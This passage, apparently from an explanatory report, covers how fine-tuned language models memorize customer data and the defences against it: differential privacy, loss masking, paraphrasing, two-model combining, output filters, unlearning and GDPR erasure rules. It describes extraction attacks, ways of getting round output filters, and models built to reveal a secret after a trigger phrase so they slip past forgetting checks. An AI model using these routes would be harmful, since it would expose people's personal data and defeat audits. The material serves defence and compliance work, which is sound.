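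These results are promising for a company that mainly wants to change a model's tone or the format of its replies. They don't show how much the model learned, because the study gives no perplexity for Llama 2 before fine-tuning. The attacks were also fairly simple, and none used a reference model trained on similar text.

### Stopping sooner

Developers often keep the version of a model with the lowest loss on held-out data, but that version may already have memorized many records. Ilić and colleagues selected their models this way, and their attack still identified most of the records used to fully fine-tune GPT-2.

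In Hou and colleagues' LoRA experiments, perplexity on held-out text fell for the first few epochs and then rose, while the membership attack kept improving. Training past the point of lowest perplexity made the model both less useful and less private.

Stopping even earlier can reduce leakage further, but with some loss of accuracy. Even a single epoch may be too many, as Zhang and colleagues found for full fine-tuning. The internet provider could plant canaries, save the model several times during each epoch, and test each saved version for canary extraction and for accuracy on held-out tickets. It could then choose the most accurate version that meets its limit on leakage.

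### Leaving personal details out of the loss

The company can also tell the training software to ignore personal details when it calculates the loss:

> loss = −sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens), over tokens that are not personal details

Training would then no longer directly raise the probability of "0148" after "617-555-" in Marta Quill's ticket. Unlike scrubbing, this leaves real names and numbers in the text, so the model doesn't learn to write "[PHONE]" in its replies.

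But the model still receives the details as input when it predicts the words that follow them. In a ticket that begins "Customer: Marta Quill. Router drops the connection every evening", the software ignores the loss on her name but not on her complaint, so training makes the complaint more likely after her name. Someone who prompts the model with "Customer: Marta Quill." might get the complaint back, or a diagnosis if the model was trained on a hospital's records.

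The closest evidence comes from Szep and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on documents containing personal details that the models were not trained to write. The fine-tuned models often produced no more correct names than the base model did, which suggests that masking the loss on personal details can help protect them. However, the experiments tested whether the models could produce a name from the surrounding text, but not the reverse.

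Masking depends on the same imperfect detectors as scrubbing. Goldfish loss needs no detector because it leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the loss, which makes it harder for the model to reproduce long passages. It protects short secrets less well. If it skipped a quarter of the tokens, there would be a 32% chance that it skipped none of the last four digits of a phone number. Even if it skipped one digit, an attacker would have only ten values to try.

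Szep and colleagues tried a stronger approach, alternating ordinary training with steps that discouraged the model from producing personal details. This method preserved task performance but left more personal details in the model than the other methods they tested, apparently because the two training goals conflicted.

### Rewriting or removing the riskiest records

Zhang and colleagues' method, SOFT, rewrites only the records that seem easiest to identify. It trains the model for one epoch on all the original records. At each later epoch, it calculates the average loss on a held-out set and selects every training record with a lower loss. A commercial language model then paraphrases part of each selected record, by default the second half, and training continues with the paraphrased versions.

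Zhang and colleagues tested SOFT on Llama 3.2 3B with 1,000 training texts from each of six sources. At a 1% false positive rate, the reference-model attack identified 2% to 9% of the training texts with SOFT, compared with 70% to 90% with ordinary full fine-tuning. On scientific papers, perplexity was 12.26 before fine-tuning, 9.78 after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.49 with SOFT. SOFT therefore lost about 29% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, though Zhang and colleagues describe the difference as an increase of only 7% over ordinary fine-tuning.

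SOFT did less well when the attacker knew how it worked. An attacker who paraphrased the candidate texts in the same way found 13.6% of members, about four times the 3.3% found by the same attack without paraphrasing, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the defence was unaffected. The overall AUC hardly changed, rising from 0.568 to 0.575.

They also compared SOFT with LoRA trained under differential privacy (DP) on Llama 3.2 1B. DP needed an ε of 100 to reach about the same perplexity as SOFT, and at that setting it leaked more. This was a difficult test for DP because there were so few training texts.

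A bigger problem for customer data is that Zhang and colleagues tested SOFT only against membership inference, so their results don't show that it would stop anyone from extracting a phone number. A faithful paraphrase of "Please call back on 617-555-0148" still contains the number, and the model has already trained on the original in the first round. SOFT may also never select a ticket for paraphrasing if an unusual number keeps the ticket's average loss high.

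A simpler approach is to delete risky records. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that learns from one fine-tuning run which sequences a model tends to memorize, then ranks the sequences in a new dataset by how likely they are to be memorized, before training starts. Removing the highest-ranked sequences reduced memorization in Qwen2.5 1.5B, and a comparison with random deletion showed that the smaller dataset was not the reason. Removing the top 10% raised perplexity by at most 1.6% and changed accuracy on each benchmark by at most 1.7 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance. A company training a support model should check whether the deleted tickets include the only examples of a rare fault.

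### A guarantee from combining two models

SCP-Δr, a method from Segal and colleagues, comes closer to a guarantee. It splits the records in two and fine-tunes a separate model on each half. When a user sends a prompt, the software runs both models and combines their predictions for each token. If all of Marta Quill's tickets are in one half, nothing in the other model's fine-tuning data makes her phone number a more likely prediction.

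Suppose the next token is a digit. The model trained on her ticket gives the correct digit a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01, while the other model gives every digit 0.1. Taking the lower probability for each digit and rescaling so that they add up to 1 still gives the correct digit a probability of about 0.53, because the first model gives the other nine digits only 0.01 each.

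To correct for this, the software first divides each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, which is about 0.016 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. The correct digit then scores 58 in the first model and 1 in the second, and each wrong digit scores 0.64 in the first and 1 in the second. The software takes the lower of each digit's two scores and rescales the results into probabilities, which gives the correct digit only 15%. The chance of producing the whole four-digit ending falls from about 7.7% to 0.05%, compared with 0.01% for guessing.

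The full method also compares each fine-tuned model with the base model. The software keeps the ten tokens that contribute most to the difference and resets the rest to the base model's relative scores. This removes most of fine-tuning's changes before the software combines the two fine-tuned models.

The proof compares the combined model with a similar one that didn't train on the record. For a token that the resetting step covers in the comparison models, it gives

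> probability with the record ≤ 1.053 × R × probability without it

R is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the model trained with the record, divided by the same mean in the model trained without it. If R is 1 for each of four random digits, the chance of producing all four rises from 0.01% to at most 0.0123%. Differential privacy at ε = 5 allows a chance of up to 1.5% for the same secret.

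That comparison is too favorable to the new method, because its guarantee depends on much stronger conditions. Segal and colleagues expect R to be small for most prompts and support this with measurements, but they don't prove it. At least one of the two models must also have been trained without the record or anything equivalent to it. The company can keep each customer's tickets in the same half of the data, but a relative's ticket in the other half could contain the same phone number. Segal and colleagues cite earlier work in which related methods still gave comparable protection when up to a third of the data overlapped, although that result was experimental.

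Customer-level DP doesn't depend on that assumption about duplicates, and its limit applies to the trained weights, whereas SCP-Δr limits only the output of the combined system. SCP-Δr adds no noise, but it needs two fine-tuned models and the base model for every reply. The company can run all three in parallel, which takes more memory and computing power.

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B with full fine-tuning. The last column gives the score on comparable data the model was not trained on.

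| Test | One fine-tuned model | Combined models | Unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ID numbers extracted | 73% | Under 0.1% | About 0% |
| Average digits extracted per ID | 7.4 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Average canary exposure, three copies | 28 bits | 1.4 bits | 1.4 bits |
| Next tokens recovered from mathematics abstracts | 84% | 46% | 38% |

The method almost eliminated extraction of random secrets. In the last row, ordinary training text was somewhat easier to recover than unseen text, so the combined model still leaked a little. The attackers in these tests used no reference model, although the researchers argue that one would have helped little with random words and digits.

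On held-out text, the combined system predicted the next token correctly 50% of the time for mathematics abstracts, 39% for stories and 72% for code, compared with 47%, 37% and 67% for the single model. These results don't show that the protection improves accuracy, because the single model had trained on only half the data, for 50 epochs, and was probably overfitted. A company would need to compare the system with one well-tuned model trained on all its records. The system would also be likely to lose facts that appear in only one half of the records, such as the reset procedure for a rare router.

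### Limiting what users can ask for

A company can hide token probabilities from users without retraining the model. This blocks the most direct form of attacks like EZ-MIA and makes it harder to find a secret that the model rarely outputs, but it doesn't protect a secret that appears in the reply. OpenAI's GPT-5 already returned no token probabilities when Liu and colleagues reviewed commercial services.

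Query limits help most with secrets that the model has only partly memorized. In the earlier example, the last four digits of Marta Quill's number would probably appear at least once in 1,000 replies, but have only about a 12% chance of appearing in 50. With a limit of 50 queries per account, an attacker with 20 accounts could still make 1,000 attempts. If the model outputs the number every time, a limit doesn't help, because one query is enough to reveal it.

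The best decoding settings for preventing leaks also depend on how well the model has memorized the secret. Limiting the choice to the 40 most likely tokens at each step blocks any secret that contains a less likely token. Always choosing the most likely token blocks more secrets, but the model will then output any remaining secret every time. The company should at least prevent users from changing these settings, because an attacker could otherwise choose whichever ones leak the most.

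Liu and colleagues tested several measures together on Llama 3.1 8B, using passages from books. With the original model, they estimated that an attacker could extract about 20% of passages in fewer than 2³² (about 4 billion) attempts. Training the model to follow instructions, and then to prefer replies that don't copy text, reduced this to 0.4%. Limiting access to token probabilities lowered it to 0.03%.

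These percentages are pessimistic estimates, not counts of successful attacks, and part of the final drop comes from assuming a weaker attacker. The passages came from pretraining text, so they may not apply to a company's support tickets. The experiment didn't measure how the changes affected accuracy on other tasks.

### Filtering the replies

An output filter checks each reply before the user sees it. The provider could block any reply that contains a phone number from its customer database, but an exact-match filter would miss "617 555 0148" if the database uses hyphens. Removing spaces and punctuation before comparing numbers would fix that case, but an attacker could still ask for the number in words, backwards or one digit at a time.

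Longer passages are even harder to match, because a model can change a few words and still reveal everything important. Bossy and colleagues found significantly more memorization of clinical notes when they counted outputs that closely resembled the originals as well as exact copies. An exact-match filter would have let the close matches through.

A filter based on a list of real customers can also leak information. If an attacker asks the assistant to repeat 100 phone numbers, one at a time, and the filter blocks three, the attacker can reasonably conclude that those three belong to customers. It is safer to block everything that looks like a phone number, except the company's own published numbers. The assistant then can't read a customer's number back to them for confirmation, so the company would need ordinary software for that step.

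Filters, query limits and hidden probabilities all stop working once an attacker has the weights, because the attacker can run the model without the company's software. Segal and colleagues' method also fails in that case, because someone with both fine-tuned models can query only the one that trained on Marta Quill's tickets.

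## Can a customer's data be removed after training?

Suppose Marta Quill cancels her contract and asks the internet provider to delete everything it holds about her. Deleting her ten tickets from the database takes minutes. But the fine-tuned model may still output her phone number, which isn't stored in any single part of its weights. The provider can either retrain the model without her tickets or try unlearning, which means changing the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen them.

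### What EU law requires

In the EU, *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that a company erase their personal data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists these grounds, which include that the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or that the person has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis for using the data. Under the regulation's *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*, the company normally has a month to tell the person what it has done.

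Whether a deletion request covers the model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators have to judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract their data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. In judging this, regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

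This test applies to each person, so a company can't pass it with an average such as an AUC. It also covers probabilistic extraction, so a phone number that the model outputs once in 400 attempts could matter. Regulators may expect less testing of an internal model than of a public one, but they should still consider what would happen if the model were leaked. The EDPB treats information encoded in a model's parameters as potentially personal, so Scatter Lab's argument that "vector values" can't leak is unlikely to succeed.

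If a company trained on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can fine it or order it to erase that data. If the company can't erase only part of the dataset, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, but may consider that the company could retrain instead. The European Data Protection Board mentions unlearning only as one of several extra safeguards a company might offer, and doesn't say that it satisfies an erasure request.

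In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR. Under one amendment, a company that finds sensitive data, such as health information, unintentionally included in its AI training data would have to remove it. But Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes an exception for cases where removal would take disproportionate effort, notably where the model has memorized the data and the company would have to re-engineer the model. The company could then keep the data out of the model's outputs instead.

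The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that their position keeps a similar exception for cases where deletion is technically impossible. It also keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the EDPB's test would probably still apply. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

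The exception would let some companies hide what a model has memorized instead of removing it, but only for sensitive data they didn't set out to collect. A hospital that deliberately fine-tunes a model on its patients' letters could hardly rely on the exception.

### Training again without the customer

The surest way to remove Marta Quill's tickets is to go back to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning without them, because the new model can't have memorized anything from records it wasn't trained on.

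Retraining a fine-tuned model without the customer's data is usually cheap. Training is commonly estimated to take about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Three passes over 10,000 tickets of 100 tokens each come to 3 million tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly 20 minutes on one A100 card at realistic speeds. At $2 an hour, that costs less than a dollar. LoRA needs somewhat less computation than full fine-tuning.

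Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes five million times as much computation. It would take about 180 years on one card, and renting the hardware would cost around $3 million however many cards shared the work. No developer could do that for every deletion request. With LoRA, the provider keeps the base model and replaces only the small add-on file.

Retraining the add-on is less work than the other steps needed to remove a customer's data. The provider has to find every record that contains her details, including replies that quote her emails and the ticket her brother wrote about her dialysis machine. It has to delete the old add-on file, its backups and any copy a contractor holds. If it used the old model to write synthetic tickets, those may contain her number too. It also has to test the new model before customers use it. If the base model learned her number from an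 old web page, retraining the add-on won't remove it.

A company can reduce the computation needed for retraining by splitting its data. It might divide its customers into ten groups, train a separate add-on for each group and combine the ten models' predictions to generate each reply. If all of Marta Quill's records are in one group, the company can remove them by retraining only that group's add-on. But each model learns from a tenth of the data, which may lower accuracy, and every reply requires running all ten models.

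The saving also shrinks if requests arrive together. Ten requests spread at random over ten groups would affect about 6.5 groups on average, so handling them in one batch would save only about a third of the computation. Splitting isn't worth the trouble when retraining everything costs a dollar. It makes more sense for a company with hundreds of millions of records, or one that already splits its customers for another reason, as Segal and colleagues' two-model method requires.

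### How unlearning changes a model

Unlearning starts from the model that has already seen the record. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, adding the gradient instead of subtracting it so that the loss on the record rises:

> new weights = old weights + learning rate × gradient of the loss on the record

In the first section's example, training lowered the loss on "0148" from 9.2 to about 0.4. Ideally, gradient ascent would raise it back to 9.2 and stop, but the loss has no upper limit and nothing in the method makes it stop there. Under the 1 − p rule described earlier, the push also gets stronger as a digit becomes less likely, growing about tenfold as the digit's probability falls from 90% to near zero. If the process runs too long, the model can lose the ability to write phone numbers, or even ordinary sentences.

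Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows the process down as it succeeds. It multiplies each gradient ascent step by a weight:

> weight = 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

Here r is the record's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a setting that controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, the weight starts at 1 and drops to 0.18 when the record is a tenth as likely as it was before unlearning, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. The falling weight makes a collapse less likely, but Szep and colleagues cite studies that found instability and a loss of general ability with both NPO and gradient ascent.

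UnDial, an unlearning method, gives the model a fixed target. The software runs a frozen copy of the model over the text and subtracts a constant from the copy's raw score for the token that the model should forget. It then converts the scores to probabilities and trains the model to match them.

Suppose the copy gives the correct digit a 90% probability and splits the other 10% equally among the nine wrong digits. Subtracting 5 from the correct digit's score divides its odds by about 148. This lowers its probability to 5.7% and raises that of each wrong digit to about 10.5%. Training stops changing the model once its probabilities match these.

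The software still has to subtract the right constant. A model trained without the ticket would give every digit a probability of about 10%. If the software subtracted 10 instead of 5, the correct digit would fall to 0.04%, and an attacker who could see the probabilities might notice that one digit in each position is unusually unlikely. Those four digits would reveal the number. The goal should therefore be to match the probability that a model trained without the record would give the secret, rather than to make that probability as low as possible.

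TOFU, a widely used unlearning test, uses models fine-tuned on questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. It tries to remove some of the authors from the models, then compares the results with models that never trained on those authors. The original paper concluded that none of the methods it first tested unlearned effectively.

### Teaching a model to withhold

A company can also train the model not to reveal personal details. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Szep and colleagues took passages from their records that contained at least two personal details within 20 tokens. They used the original text as the rejected reply and the same text with the details masked as the preferred one. Each prompt also included an instruction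 to withhold all personal information.

A model can learn to write a mask where it would otherwise have written "Quill", but the link between Quill's ticket and her name may survive in the weights. A prompt that differs from the training examples, or one without the instruction, could still make the model output her name.

There is evidence that memorized text survives related kinds of training. Xiong and colleagues describe a study of code-writing models in which much of the data memorized during fine-tuning remained after reinforcement learning from human feedback, another way of training on preferences. They also describe an attack that pushed a chat model back toward its earlier behaviour and made it output up to 150 times as much memorized text as ordinary queries did.

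Withholding may be enough if Marta Quill worries only about strangers using the support chat, but it protects her much less if a contractor has the weights. The EDPB's test covers direct extraction from the model as well as queries, so a company that relies on withholding has addressed only the queries.

### Szep and colleagues' comparison

Szep and colleagues made the fullest comparison of these methods on real personal records, using Llama 3.2 1B and the three datasets described earlier. During fine-tuning, they used DP and regularization, their name for the alternating method mentioned in the previous section, in which UnDial supplies the steps that discourage personal details. After fine-tuning, they used UnDial and preference training. They also tried preference training on a model fine-tuned with DP.

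These are the results for the hospital discharge summaries. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plan matches the real one in meaning. The last two columns show results with the plain prefix.

| Method | Task score | Correct names, greedy decoding, first letter given | Correct names, 32 samples per prefix | Any name in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.523 | 25 | 82 | 1,940 |
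| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.715 | 91 | 71 | 1,604 |
| DP (ε = 2) | 0.691 | 43 | Not reported | 1,143 |
| DP (ε = 6) | 0.699 | 30 | 91 | 161 |
| UnDial | 0.673 | 31 | 43 | 1,587 |
| Regularization | 0.677 | 6,841 | Not reported | 5,388 |
| Preference training | 0.708 | 31 | 42 | 1,163 |
| DP (ε = 6), then preference training | 0.682 | 34 | 107 | 155 |

For the other two datasets, the task scores are accuracy at classifying financial documents by type and F1 for filling in the pathology fields. The names from the financial documents come from greedy decoding. Greedy decoding produced no correct names from the pathology reports with any method, so the last column uses 32 samples.

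| Method | Financial texts, accuracy | Correct names | Pathology reports, F1 | Correct names, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.1% | 3,402 | 0.289 | 72 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.2% | 3,601 | 0.862 | 63 |
| DP (ε = 2) | 66.2% | 3,304 | Not reported | Not reported |
| DP (ε = 6) | 74.8% | 3,563 | 0.551 | 60 |
| UnDial | 76.2% | 2,717 | 0.719 | 56 |
| Regularization | 81.1% | 3,297 | Not reported | Not reported |
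| Preference training | 79.2% | 2,616 | Not reported | Not reported |

The loss of accuracy varied widely across datasets. On the discharge summaries, every method kept most of the benefit of fine-tuning. On the financial texts, accuracy fell by 6 to 21 percentage points. On the pathology reports, the smallest dataset, DP lowered the score from 0.862 to 0.551 and UnDial lowered it to 0.719, even though the fine-tuned model without either method had produced no more correct names than the base model.

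Szep and colleagues highlight that DP cut cross-memorization, the last column of the first table, by over 60% on the discharge summaries, though the drop varies with the method of counting. The total fell by 90% with the plain prefix and by 52% when the prompt included the first letter. But this measure is weak evidence of memorization, as explained earlier, and the DP model produced far fewer such names than even the base model, probably because it had become less likely to write names at all. The researchers also noticed that the DP models sometimes produced repetitive text in these tests.

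Under repeated sampling, UnDial and preference training did better than DP, with 43 and 42 correct names compared with 91. Combining DP with preference training kept DP's low score in the last column but lost preference training's advantage under sampling. Here too, the better results fall below the base model's 82, so they don't show that the models forgot particular patients. Forgetting is an even less likely explanation for UnDial's result, because the names it targeted did not overlap with those the researchers extracted in their tests. The experiment therefore shows whether unlearning some names makes a model less likely to reveal others, but not whether it removes the targeted names, which is what a company with a deletion request needs to know.

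The researchers then repeated the main methods on the discharge summaries with several random seeds. When the prompt included the first letter, the average number of correct names was 45.6 after ordinary fine-tuning, 27.3 with DP, 29.0 with UnDial and 31.0 with preference training. They conclude that even the best methods cut direct memorization by only about 40%. But the base model scored 25 without fine-tuning on the summaries, so most of the remaining names could be guesses that no method would remove. The number of different names hardly changed, averaging 14.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 13.0 and 13.8 with the three defences.

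The paper describes DP as unstable to train, with results that vary substantially between runs, but its discussion of the repeated runs calls DP the most stable approach. DP's task score did vary less between seeds than any other method's. Both descriptions may be fair if DP is hard to tune but gives consistent results with good settings.

Regularization did worst on the discharge summaries. Its 6,841 correct answers covered only 142 different names, so the model was probably repeating a few common ones.

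Preference training had a much larger effect on Llama 3.1 8B. When given the first letter, the model produced 3 correct names, down from 48. Matches with any name in the dataset fell from 7,564 to 43, and the task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. The base model matched 8,379 names, so the larger model seems to have learned very thoroughly not to write names. That is useful for a hospital whose model never needs to write them. But the model could still store the names without writing them, and the study didn't test whether further training would undo the effect.

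### Does the removal last?

Companies often keep training a model after they deploy it. If the provider unlearns Marta Quill's tickets in March and fine-tunes the same model on new tickets in April, the model could output her number again even if none of the new tickets mentions her.

Several studies have found this kind of reversal. Che and colleagues cite work in which light fine-tuning on loosely related public data caused models that had passed as "unlearned" to produce the removed text word for word again. Li and colleagues cite a separate study in which ordinary fine-tuning for another task reversed apparent forgetting, and audits that still found traces of removed information inside models. This likely happens because unlearning often does more to make a text harder to produce than to remove it from the model's weights.

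Li and colleagues' attack, described earlier, added little after unlearning with NPO. But it had never worked on random addresses either, so that result is weak evidence that a phone number has been removed.

A company that uses unlearning should therefore also test the model after further training. It could fine-tune the unlearned model briefly on unrelated tickets, repeat the extraction test, and do the same with a model that never trained on the deleted records. If only the unlearned model starts to produce the number, the unlearning had hidden it rather than removed it. Without the second model, the company couldn't rule out that the new tickets had made the number easier to guess.

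A model retrained from the base model doesn't have this weakness, because it has nothing from the deleted tickets to recover.

### Other customers after a deletion

Even retraining can put other people's data at risk. Borkar and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that removing some people's email addresses could make other people's extractable (see the section on scrubbing).

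One possible explanation is that some memorized details keep others from being output. Suppose two customers are called Marta, and the model answers a prompt ending in "Customer: Marta" with Marta Quill's details because they are slightly more likely. Someone using greedy decoding would never see the other Marta's details. Once the provider removes Marta Quill's tickets, the other Marta's details become the most likely answer. The model may have retained them all along, in which case repeated sampling could have revealed them earlier.

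The risk of exposing other customers' data is not a reason to refuse a deletion request. But a company that tests only for the deleted customer's details would miss a new leak, so it should rerun its tests on a sample of the remaining customers after each retraining.

### What a company could show a regulator

When a company retrains a model to remove a customer's data, most of the evidence of removal is in the company's records. They can show which base model the company started from, which files it trained on, how it searched for the customer's details and when it deleted the old model. A regulator can check these records without attacking the model. The company still has to account for what the search missed, such as a misspelled name in someone else's ticket.

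If the company uses unlearning, it has to rely on tests, and the most convenient ones are weak. A high loss on Marta Quill's ticket shows only that the model no longer predicts that exact text well. Che and colleagues built models to evade such tests. These models output a secret after an unrelated trigger phrase, and ordinary loss checks did not detect it. Che and colleagues conclude that a claim of forgetting makes sense only relative to a particular measure, because a record can be suppressed on one measure and unchanged on another.

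Extraction tests are closer to what the law requires, but sampling can miss rare outputs. The company can instead calculate the probability that the model produces the last four digits of her number, as described earlier, and compare it with the 0.01% expected from a model that never saw the ticket. It should repeat the calculation with several prompts, since a number that is unlikely after one prompt may be likely after another.

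The EDPB says that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. It advises regulators to look for records of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, what the results were, and why the company chose its protections. It also specifically mentions privacy-preserving training such as differential privacy. If a regulator can't confirm from this material that the protections worked, it can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data.

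A company has to keep a deleted customer's phone number to check that the model no longer produces it. It could run the test immediately and then delete the number. It could also add invented customers to every training set and send deletion requests for some of them through the same process as real requests. It can keep the invented customers' details indefinitely, so it can repeat the test after every later round of training.
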